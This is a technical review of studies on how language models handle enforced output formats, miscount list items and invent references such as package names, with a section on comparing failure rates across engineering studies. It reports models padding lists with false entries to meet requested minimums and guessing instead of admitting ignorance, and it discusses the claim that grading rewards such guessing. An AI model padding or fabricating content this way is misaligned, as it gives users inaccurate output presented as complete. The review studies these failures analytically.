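Enforcing a format might guarantee valid output but make the answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, models in that study did worse when reasoning inside a JSON schema than when reasoning freely. dottxt, which has a commercial interest in the question, replied in the same year that the comparison was unfair. Asking for JSON changes the prompt, while enforcing it changes the decoder. If an experiment changes both, its results cannot show which change made the answers worse.

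In April 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models questions in science, mathematics and logic, first with no required format, then with a request for a format, and then with the same request plus enforcement. The table shows the change in accuracy for JSON in percentage points, averaged over the three subjects.

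| Model | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |

For the first six models, whose weights are public, requesting the format in the prompt lowered scores by 5.1 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 2.1. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt. The three newest commercial models lost nothing with JSON, but GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the interface enforced XML.

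In October, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing a schema helps when everything else stays the same. In one experiment, models joined the last letters of four names. They reasoned freely, and then a second model call turned the result into JSON. Enforcing the schema in this second call raised accuracy for all six Qwen models shown, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The schema required exactly four letters, so an answer with three was impossible. Across all the experiments, limits on the content of the answer helped more consistently than limits on its format, with gains of up to 17.4 points.

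One study found that enforcement does slight harm and the other that it does some good, and differences in scoring probably explain much of this. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format, so enforcement raises scores by making answers readable. When parsing fails, Lee and colleagues search the reply for the answer, so a format error alone does not lower the score. The stricter scoring is closer to engineering practice, where tools must be able to read an artefact to use it, but the more lenient scoring is a better test of whether enforcement harms reasoning.

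Small models may be more vulnerable. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can take up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that the most worrying result is a wrong answer in a valid schema. The mathematics results for SmolLM3-3B, which is about that size, are consistent with this. Its accuracy fell by 11.9 points when the prompt requested JSON and by 22.8 when the decoder enforced it. However, even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained from enforcement when it finished reasoning first.

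Both research groups recommend letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a second call or with a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before its visible reply. This should also work for engineering artefacts, but the experiments used questions with short answers. The reasoning may be harder to separate from the JSON in a reply with 25 mutants, because nearly all the work is in the JSON itself.

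Some engineers put the reasoning in a JSON field instead, which has to come before the answer field. OpenAI's interface writes fields in the order of the schema. Google Cloud writes them alphabetically within the required and optional groups unless the engineer sets the order or uses the Python library, so "answer" would normally come before "reasoning". Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends the thinking mode for this.

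## Why models miss counts and invent references

Counting a list in the prompt and writing a list of a set length are different tasks. To report how many states a controller has, a model reads a finished list and writes one number. To write 25 test cases, it has to keep a tally while composing each case and decide when to stop. Engineers mostly ask for lists of a set length, but most laboratory evidence on counting is about counting lists in the prompt.

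Researchers have tested some explanations of these failures much better than others. An explanation is shown by intervention if researchers changed the supposed cause and the errors changed too. It is supported by correlation if the supposed cause and the errors have only appeared together, and conjectured if it fits the known results but nobody has tested it directly.

### Counting a list in the prompt

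*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items and asked for only the number of items. The models failed often and in different ways. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. Nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low, while OLMo 2 32B often answered with one of a few mid-range numbers.

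Ait Hou and colleagues then looked for the correct count inside the models. A language model has dozens of layers, each of which updates several thousand numbers for every token in the text. These numbers are called the token's activity. The researchers recorded the activity at the point where the model was about to answer, and searched for a weighted sum of the numbers, known as a linear probe, that predicted the true length of the list. They tested the weights on lists they hadn't used to choose them.

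On 520 lists of common words, the readout recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong. A readout with weights fitted to shuffled counts was right only about 7% of the time, as often as a random guess.

| Model | Correct answers | True count recovered when the answer was wrong | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 86.4% | 13, 14, 15 |
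| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 89.1% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 96.4% | 11, 10, 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.3% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 95.3% | 11, 8, 9 |

A readout proves that an outsider can work out the count from the model's activity, but not that the model uses that information. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested whether six open models use it by changing the readable count at the last token of the prompt. The answer stayed the same almost everywhere they tried this. When they instead shifted the count at every item in the list, about halfway through the layers, the answer changed in three of the six models.

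When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted the readout only to lists of up to 10 items, it got every longer list wrong, predicting about 10 each time. The models therefore do not seem to have a simple counter that keeps going up.

Newer models can count short lists. In *The Position Curse* (May 2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had models count lists of up to 20 letters or words. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, was right 78% of the time, the next size up 96% and the 9-billion-parameter model 100%. Part of the improvement may come from the prompts, which contained three worked examples, whereas Ait Hou and colleagues gave none.

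Every model still loses count when a list of identical items is long enough. Dai and Fan asked 205 models, some from 2026, to count the items in strings such as "a, a, a". Half of them lost count by about 50 items, and the best counted correctly up to 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Turning on the reasoning mode made no difference to the typical result. Identical items are unusually hard to count because a model cannot label one "a" among many as, say, number 40. Test cases differ from one another, so a model can number them. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of their models write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%.

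### Between the count and the answer

If a model encodes the correct count internally but gives a wrong answer, the error arises between that encoding and the output. Two studies from May 2026 locate the error at different points.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to a late feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token's activity separately. Switching off the block changed the wrong answer, so the block helps cause it.

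The evidence is mixed for Venkatesh's stronger claim that the block overwrites a correct count. Applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of which number ranks highest at that stage. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correct 10 ranked highest before the block and 14 after it. In the other two models, the highest-ranked number was already wrong (12 and 7) before the block replaced it with 8, although a correct count could still be read from their activity.

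Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes wrong counts to the way models represent the count internally. A model's output step scores each token by comparing the model's final activity with that token's stored weights. If both are pictured as arrows, activity that points the same way as the arrow for "7" raises the score for "7", and activity at right angles to it has no effect. In the models Garcia examined, the arrow for the count was almost at right angles to the arrows for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032 (1 would mean the same direction), so the count had little direct effect on the digits' scores.

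That figure is about what chance would produce. Qwen3-8B, Garcia's main model, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The measurement shows that the digits have no special connection to the count, but it doesn't show that something separated them.

Garcia's retraining experiments are more informative:

| Qwen3-8B, counting things named in a paragraph | Choosing among nine digits only | Writing freely |
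|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Output weights of the nine digits retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| A small part of attention retrained | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. Garcia's readout used the activity at the words being counted, but the model writes its answer from the last token of the prompt, so attention has to move the count there. The table suggests that this step is the weak point. However, training on counting examples may have created a new route for the count instead of repairing the old one.

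Venkatesh and Garcia agree that the count exists but disagree about where it gets lost. They tested different models on different tasks, so both could be right. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 27B both tend to replace an odd count with a nearby even one, but that this shared error needed different remedies. Reversing and halving the output of a late block corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. For Qwen, the change also spoiled 182 answers while correcting 84. Interventions have shown that late processing causes some miscounts, but there is good evidence against a single fault common to all models.

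### Token splitting, attention and common numbers

Older explanations place the problem earlier, in how the model takes in the list. One is that a model may receive an unusual word as several tokens, and so receive more pieces than there are items. Two results are evidence against this. All seven models in the study by Ait Hou and colleagues did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings in lists of 15 had about four times as many tokens per item. Every word in Venkatesh's lists was a single token, and three models still miscounted.

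Models count some kinds of item more accurately than others, and tokens do not explain the difference. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, had four models count addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. They highlight differences of more than 40 points between the easiest and hardest kinds, but only OpenAI's o3 had a difference that large. It was about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. When the lists were equally long in tokens, all four models had differences of more than 25 points. Putting tags around the items helped only DeepSeek-V3 much. These experiments are strong evidence against token splitting as the cause of errors in counting items. It remains a plausible cause of errors in counting characters, since a model does not receive the letters of a word one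 by one.

Thinly spread attention does not explain why models miscount short lists. The shares of attention that a token gives to other tokens add up to 1, so each item gets less as the list grows. If this caused the miscounts, accuracy should decline steadily with length, but Qwen 2.5 32B went from 100% at 10 items to 5% at 11 and did better again at even lengths. Venkatesh measured how evenly attention covered the ten words, on a scale with a maximum of 2.30. Llama 3.2 1B, which miscounted, scored 2.17, almost the same as Qwen2.5 7B, which counted correctly and scored 2.13. Thinly spread attention might still explain miscounts in long lists, because Dai and Fan found that the readable count weakens beyond the length at which a model loses track, though other causes could produce this correlation.

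The idea that models favour common numbers comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argued that a system trained to predict text will favour probable answers even when probability should not matter. In the paper's example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text.

Later results confirm that models favour certain numbers, but give only weak support to the idea that they do so because those numbers are common in the training text. Models pushed beyond their limits in Dai and Fan's experiment often gave round numbers or were wrong by exactly 100. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often each number occurred in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents. Frequency correlated with accuracy overall (0.66), but not for lists of eight or more items (−0.12), where the errors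 matter most. Later training contributes something, as the advantage of even lengths over odd ones rose from 47 to 77 points after Qwen 2.5 32B was trained to follow instructions.

### Writing a list of a set length

The clearest example of a running tally with a decision attached comes from line breaks. Much text on the web has lines of a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to know when a line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this:

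1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Attention compares this total with the width of the earlier lines, which gives the number of characters left.
3. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word.
4. If the word does not fit, the model writes a line break.

When the researchers replaced the activity for one character count with that typical of another, the model changed its decision about the line break. These interventions show that a model can keep a tally and act on it. The tally is slightly imprecise, since a readout of it was typically off by about five characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned this skill from a vast number of examples, but few documents on the web were written to meet a request for exactly 25 test cases.

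Models also seem to form a rough plan of how much they will write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to school mathematics problems from its internal activity before the first word. Their average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. Shifting the activity along the length direction they had found made answers longer or shorter. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had already changed the length of summaries by scaling a few internal values. These interventions show that internal activity affects length, but an error of 42 tokens is far too large for an exact count.

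A model can write a correct text and still fail to stop in time. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model often met the request and then kept writing. The researchers cut each finished text at the first sentence end where it had enough words and the requested number of sentences. This raised the share of texts that met every requirement on length, vocabulary and sentence structure from 14% to 42%, so failing to stop was a large part of the problem, at least in this experiment.

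If a model's internal tally is unreliable, the model can keep a count in the text instead. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) had models write a number before every word, counting down to 1, and then removed the numbers. They requested lengths from 1 to 1,000 words.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, with countdown |
|---|---|---|
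| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

With the countdown, each number depends only on the one before it, and the model no longer has to keep track of the target because it stops after 1. The reasoning model o4-mini gained little, and it sometimes refused or broke off after a few numbers. In another test, the countdown lowered the quality of GPT-4.1's answers, though writing a draft first recovered part of the loss.

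An intervention has shown that numbering helps with word counts. It should also help with test cases or mutants, but this is still a conjecture because Xie and Lee did not test lists of items. An engineer can easily try it by putting a number field at the start of each item. Counting down from 25 may work better than counting up, since the number on the last item then signals the end of the list.

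The wording of a request also affects whether a model meets a required count. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models succeeded 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". A positive sentence with the number at the end reached only 36.7%, so removing the negative was not enough to restore accuracy. Every wording required the same counting and the same stopping point, so some failures must begin when the model processes the target number. The experiment does not show why the position of the number matters so much.

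### Requests for more items than exist

A requested count can lead a model to add false content. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open models real documents with a known number of items to extract, such as requests in an email. One email contained a single request, but when the schema required at least three items, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a remark from the same email and the closing words "Thanks, Alan".

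Across all documents with too few items to meet a stated minimum, showing the minimum without enforcing it raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. A maximum, or a minimum that the document could meet, had hardly any such effect. The models evidently treated the minimum as a target. Only the stated count changed, so the comparison is an intervention. Most of the added entries were real text from the document, so checking that each entry occurs in the source would accept about half of them.

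The usual remedies can make the output worse. When a program returned the validation error to Qwen3.5-9B and asked again, padding rose from 10% to 69%. A repair loop that insists on ten test cases for a requirement with only six distinct cases could also increase padding. Allowing "N/A" as an entry under an enforced minimum reduced padding from 90.1% to 51.0%. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items. Commercial models may pad less. Barali and Paudel cite an earlier test in which GPT-5.5 filled a list of this kind with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials.

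### Does training reward guessing?

Padding fills a gap because the request leaves one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a broader argument of this sort about invented facts. It runs as follows:

1. The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate the statistics of its training text, so it learns to write what is plausible.
2. Writing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is true, because any model that writes can also serve as a judge. One simply accepts the statements to which it gives a high probability.
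3. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell the true one from a false one.
4. A model that answers such questions anyway must therefore make mistakes.
5. Later training aims at high scores on tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
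6. A guess can then only gain points, so later training preserves the habit of guessing.

The first four steps rest on a mathematical result. Leaving out some correction terms, it is

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements,

where the judge faces equal numbers of true and false statements. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simple estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

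The last two steps concern incentives. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and deducts nothing for a wrong one, a model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average. Guessing would then score higher than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right were above 75%.

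The argument also extends to software packages. Whether a little-known package exists is nearly as arbitrary as a person's birthday, and a model usually gets no credit on a coding test if uncertainty about a package name leads it to write no code.

This explanation depends on the claim about grading, because the mathematical result applies only to a model that answers, and a model that always declined would make no false statements. Kalai and colleagues support the claim by reasoning and by examining how common tests award points, but they did not train the same model under two grading schemes. AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, provides some correlational support. Barali and Paudel report its finding that training models to reason lowered their rate of declining by 24% on average. The unlearning experiments on package names show that training against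 invented names can remove many of them, but not that ordinary grading caused them.

Package names also follow conventions, unlike birthdays. Five models from four companies invented many of the same names, which suggests that they extended a shared pattern too far instead of guessing separately. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors by models that have learned a pattern badly, but their estimate, which is based on facts that appear once in the training data, does not cover them. Penalising wrong answers would also do little if the model gives the false name a high probability. Many invented packages came back every time the prompt was repeated, so models may often give false names a high probability.

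The argument is a proof about idealised models in the first stage of training. Some correlational evidence suggests that it also explains why models invent packages, but this remains a conjecture.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have also found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on names of athletes, films, cities and songs. Some patterns of activity appeared for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. Strengthening the pattern for unfamiliar names made the model decline questions it could normally answer, while strengthening the one for familiar names made it invent facts about people who do not exist.

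Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions about a person, but a familiar name switches this default off. The model answers that Michael Jordan played basketball, but declines to answer about the made-up Michael Batkin unless the researchers artificially turn on the signal for a known name. The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

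For questions about named people and things, interventions have shown that this signal affects whether a model declines or invents. Applying this finding to packages is conjecture. One reason for doubt is that the name was in the question in these experiments, so the model could react to it before answering, whereas an invented package name first appears in the model's own reply. Any signal of unfamiliarity from the complete name would come only after the model had written it, and in ordinary generation the model cannot delete it. The Karpathy example is closer to the package case, because the model had to produce a title.

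### When every valid name is in the prompt

Neither account fits closed references well. If the prompt lists all five states of a door controller, the model does not need to recall them from training, so the argument from arbitrary facts does not apply. The incentive to guess may still exist, but it does not explain why a model would guess when it could copy. Familiarity does not help either, since the number 9 and the word "obstacle" are familiar in general and are wrong here only because this controller does not contain them.

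Valle and colleagues found errors even when the prompt contained the whole state machine, so names missing from the prompt cannot be the only cause. A more likely cause is that models fail to look up the right item. Qwen3.5 9B, which counted lists of up to 20 items perfectly, correctly named an item in a 20-item list 83.9% of the time when its position was given from the start, but only 16.1% of the time when it was given from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list in 27% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on such questions, and its accuracy on short Python expressions that pick items from lists rose from 32.2% to 70.8%, so the weakness affects code and training can reduce it.

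This evidence applies directly to artefacts that refer to items by position, such as "the third transition" or the second-to-last entry in a list. A model can more easily look up a state by a number or name written next to it, because it can search for a match. Engineers should therefore give every element an explicit identifier and avoid references that depend on order. However, a wrong position usually leads to another existing item, so the reference is wrong but not invented.

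When a model uses a name that appears nowhere in the prompt, the most likely cause is its tendency to write what usually comes next in similar text. A condition in a door controller often tests for an obstacle, and a model that has seen many such controllers may give "obstacle" a higher probability than the variable the engineer defined, perhaps "blk_2". The tendency to produce certain numbers when counting would be a similar effect. For closed references this explanation is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it by giving a model the same state machine twice, once with ordinary names and once with meaningless labels. If this tendency causes the errors, the meaningless labels should change which names the model invents, and probably how often it invents them. If the errors come from failures to look up the valid names, they should depend more on how many valid names there are than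 on what the names mean.

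## Comparing failure rates across studies

Published failure rates for engineering artefacts range from almost zero to more than 60%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted, how many attempts they gave the model, and which program they used to check the result.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the lowest and highest rates for individual models, except for the causal diagrams, where the rate pools all the models. The dates are release dates for the state-machine study and dates of testing or publication for the others.

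| Case | Failure counted | Out of | Attempts allowed | Validator | Models and dates | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines, Valle and colleagues | Missing mutant | Mutants requested | 1 | Count of returned mutants | Eight, March 2023 to September 2024 | 0–7% |
| State machines, Valle and colleagues | Mutant that does not compile | Mutants returned | 1 | Simulink | The same eight | 18–38% |
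| Causal diagrams, Schoenberg and colleagues | Diagram with too few loops | Tests with a minimum number of loops | 1 | Program that counts loops | Eleven, March 2025 | 64% |
| Alloy tests, Cunha and Macedo | Test that fails any of four checks | Tests requested | 1 | Alloy and the correct formulas | Four, 2025 | 4–33% |
| SysML v2, LaVoie and colleagues | Rejected system model | System models requested | 1, before repairs | SysIDE | Four, July 2026 | 17–61% |
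| Packages, Churilov | Invented name | Package mentions | 1 | PyPI and npm | Five, April 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| Simple CAD shapes, Wang and colleagues | Part without a valid solid | Parts requested | Up to 4 | CadQuery and a geometry check | Seven general-purpose models, May 2026 | 11–25% |
| CAD from text, Zheng and colleagues | Part without a valid solid | Parts requested | Up to 3 | Fusion 360 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, September 2026 | 1.5% |
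| CAD from images, Lu and colleagues | Failed execution | All executions | Until one works | CAD kernel | GPT-5.5, October 2026 | 16.5% |
| JSON, Verma | Rejected reply | All replies, including retries | Up to 4 per step | Pydantic | Nine, August 2026 | 4–66% |

Rates within one row are mostly comparable because the models had the same tasks and validator. The set-up can still favour one model, as the Alloy prompts favoured GPT-5.

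Rates from different rows are rarely comparable. GPT-5.5 appears in two of the CAD rows, with failure rates of 1.5% and 16.5%. The first is the share of parts that failed on every attempt, and the second is the share of all executions that failed. If each attempt failed independently 16.5% of the time, three attempts in a row would all fail only 0.4% of the time. The difference in definition could therefore explain more than the whole gap, and the tasks also differed.

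The Alloy and SysML v2 rows are a closer match because both give the share of first attempts that failed, and both concern languages with few public examples. But an Alloy test describes one small situation while a SysML v2 file describes a whole system, and the studies used different language models. The higher SysML v2 rates therefore do not show that SysML v2 is the harder language.

A single set of replies can also produce very different failure rates, all of them correct. In Verma's experiment, Pydantic rejected 28.2% of all replies and 24.3% of first attempts. The average of the nine models' rates was lower, at 16.7%, because one weak model no longer dominated the result. Only 25 of the 973 runs, or 2.6%, failed to finish all three steps. An engineer who pays for each reply needs the 28.2% figure, while one who only cares whether an answer eventually arrives needs the 2.6% figure.

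A reader can sometimes convert between rates, such as invented packages per mention and invented packages per reply. But they cannot calculate a first-attempt success rate from the success rate after retries without a record of the attempts.

Changing the validator changes the rate even if the outputs stay the same, as Churilov's corrections to the package rates showed.

### Yield as a product

Yield, the number of usable items divided by the number requested, equals the count ratio c multiplied by the pass rate at each check:

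Y = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

This works only if each pᵢ is a conditional pass rate, the share of items that pass check i among those that passed all earlier checks. The number of items that pass one check is then the denominator for the next, so the intermediate numbers cancel and leave usable items divided by requested items.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 258 Alloy tests that Cunha and Macedo requested show the difference. The first row combines the count ratio with the first pass rate, because the study does not separate missing tests from tests that did not parse.

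| Check | Tests left | Share of the 258 requested | Share of tests that passed the previous check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 248 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Produces an instance | 220 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| Meets earlier requirements | 212 | 0.822 | 0.964 |
| Agrees with the correct formula | 210 | 0.814 | 0.991 |

Multiplying the rates in the last column gives 0.814, the true yield. Multiplying the shares of the 258 gives 0.548, which would mean 141 usable tests instead of 210. The second result is too low because it counts a test that did not parse as a failure at all four checks. The error grows as more tests fail. For GPT-5 without example tests, the true yield was 46%, but the wrong calculation gives 5%.

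A conditional pass rate quoted alone overstates how often a model succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests passed the last check 99% of the time, but only 82% of the requested tests reached it.

Readers cannot tell which formula to use if a study does not state its denominators. For Gemma 2's pacemaker mutants, the two readings of the compile rate differed by about two usable mutants in every 25. Publishing the number of items left after each check, as Cunha and Macedo do, removes the ambiguity.

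### An average of 1.000 and a record without failures

A model can have a count ratio of 1.000 and still miss the requested count every time. If a model is asked twice for 25 mutants and returns 24, then 26, the average is 25 and the ratio is 1.000, but the exact-count rate is zero. An engineer who needs exactly 25 would have to correct both replies.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had ratios of 1.000 on all four state machines. Each ratio covers 48 requests for 25 mutants each, or 1,200 in total, so a net shortage of one mutant would have appeared as 0.999. No mutants were missing, then, unless surpluses in some requests offset shortages in others. This seems unlikely, because none of the 32 published ratios is above 1. Either the models seldom returned too many mutants or the researchers' software ignored the surplus. Only the count for each request could settle this.

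Suppose both models did meet every request. A record without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent requests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

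Valle and colleagues requested 4,800 mutants from each model, 25 per request, which makes 192 requests per model. Their cost figures for GPT-4o, €3.99 in total and €0.0208 per request, give the same number. The upper bound on the rate of wrong counts is therefore 3/192, or about 1.6%. At that rate, an engineer who sent 100 requests would have a 79% chance of at least one wrong count.

The bound depends on three assumptions:

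- All 192 replies held exactly 25 mutants.
- The requests were independent and equally likely to fail.
- Future requests resemble these.

The requests' independence is doubtful, because they concern only four state machines and differ in the examples, the temperature and how much of the machine the prompt contains. For one state machine alone, 48 requests without a failure give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. At the extreme, if all the requests for one machine succeed or fail together, there are only four independent trials and the bound is 53%. The record also can't be used to estimate the failure rate for requests for 100 mutants.

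Verma's experiment had a longer run without failures, but on an easier task. The models' stated numbers of entities and facts matched their lists in every reply that reached the check. Pydantic accepted 1,923 replies in the steps that produced these lists, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,923, or 0.16%, again assuming that the replies are independent. This bound applies only to numbers that the models chose themselves. Researchers would need about 3,000 independent requests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate for requested counts is below 0.1%.

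### How small error rates add up

An artefact with many references can fail often even if each reference is nearly always right. If each of m references is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If 4% of references are wrong, an artefact with 10 references has a 33.5% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 20 has a 55.8% chance. To keep the chance below 5% for 20 references, the error rate per reference must be no higher than 0.26%. A model that looks reliable on single references may therefore be unsuitable for large artefacts unless someone checks the references.

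Errors often come in clusters, however. A model that misremembers a variable's name may write the wrong name everywhere it occurs. The share of artefacts with an error is always

m × p ÷ e,

where e is the average number of errors in an affected artefact. With 20 references and an error rate of 4%, there are 0.8 errors per artefact on average. Independent errors give e = 1.43 and the 55.8% above. If an affected artefact has four errors on average, only 20% of artefacts are affected. If all 20 references are wrong whenever one is, the share falls to 4%. Independence is not the worst case, because errors that never occur together would affect 80% of artefacts.

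The Alloy failures were clustered too, especially across runs. Over GPT-5's three runs with the long prompt, Cunha and Macedo found 30 invalid tests. Twelve came from two sentences that GPT-5 misread every time. One was the rule about professors and colleagues. The other was that users "can see" everyone's ads, which GPT-5 took to mean that they must see them. Rewording those two sentences might remove 40% of these failures.

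Different systems also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tested 13 systems on 100 tasks that involved creating a CAD part from text, creating and then editing one, or reproducing one from a drawing. The systems scored zero in 30.2% of the 1,300 trials. On 24 tasks, at least seven systems scored zero, whereas a random spread of zeros would have produced six or seven such tasks. All 13 systems scored zero on five tasks, each of which involved creating a part and then editing it.

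When errors cluster, more artefacts are free of them, but retrying is less useful. In Verma's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 used all four attempts on 24 steps. In each of these steps, a text field was too long in the first attempt and still too long in the last.

### Do failures matter if a program discards them?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring failures that a validator catches. Models write quickly and cheaply, and a parser or compiler can reject a bad item without anyone's help. On this view, the engineer should care about the cost per usable item:

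cost per usable item = price per requested item ÷ yield

GPT-4o's mutants cost €0.83 per 1,000 requested. Since 82% of them compiled, 1,000 mutants that compile cost €1.01, a negligible increase of 18 cents.

The Alloy experiment supports the same view. A third of GPT-5 Mini's tests were invalid, but each valid test cost about a fifth as much as one from GPT-5. An engineer who compared only failure rates would have rejected the cheapest model.

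The last of the four Alloy checks, however, requires the correct formula, and the engineer wants the tests because that formula is still in doubt. The engineer can always check that a test parses and produces an instance. If the formulas for the earlier requirements are already correct, the engineer can also check the test against them. The table shows how many wrong tests would remain after the checks available in each case.

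| Model | Price per valid test | Wrong tests left after parsing and finding an instance | Wrong tests left after also checking earlier requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4 cents | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 cents | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8 cents | 23.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.3 cents | 4.9% | 2.8% |

The first two checks would discard none of Claude Opus 4.1's tests, yet almost a quarter of the tests it delivered would be wrong. Adding a third check reduces that share to 2.5%. The number of discarded items is therefore a poor guide to the quality of those that remain.

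Someone has to find the wrong tests that the validators miss. If an engineer reviews every test left after the first two checks, at $2 per test, the review costs $2.06 per valid test for GPT-5, $2.10 for GPT-5 Mini and $2.62 for Claude Opus 4.1. The models' prices differ by at most 2.5 cents, which hardly matters next to the cost of review, and GPT-5 becomes slightly cheaper than GPT-5 Mini once the review is included.

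Computer time can have the same effect. An equivalent mutant compiles and then goes through the whole test suite, so on a slow Simulink system, a mutant that fails to compile is the kind of failure that uses the least computer time.

Retries also add expense and delay. In Verma's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 replies for each run it completed, against about 3.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Haiku would have to be about a third of the price per reply to cost the same per completed run, and the engineer would still wait longer. Of 1,101 retry messages, 354 reported only that the JSON did not parse, although the reply also broke another rule that the model would have to satisfy next.

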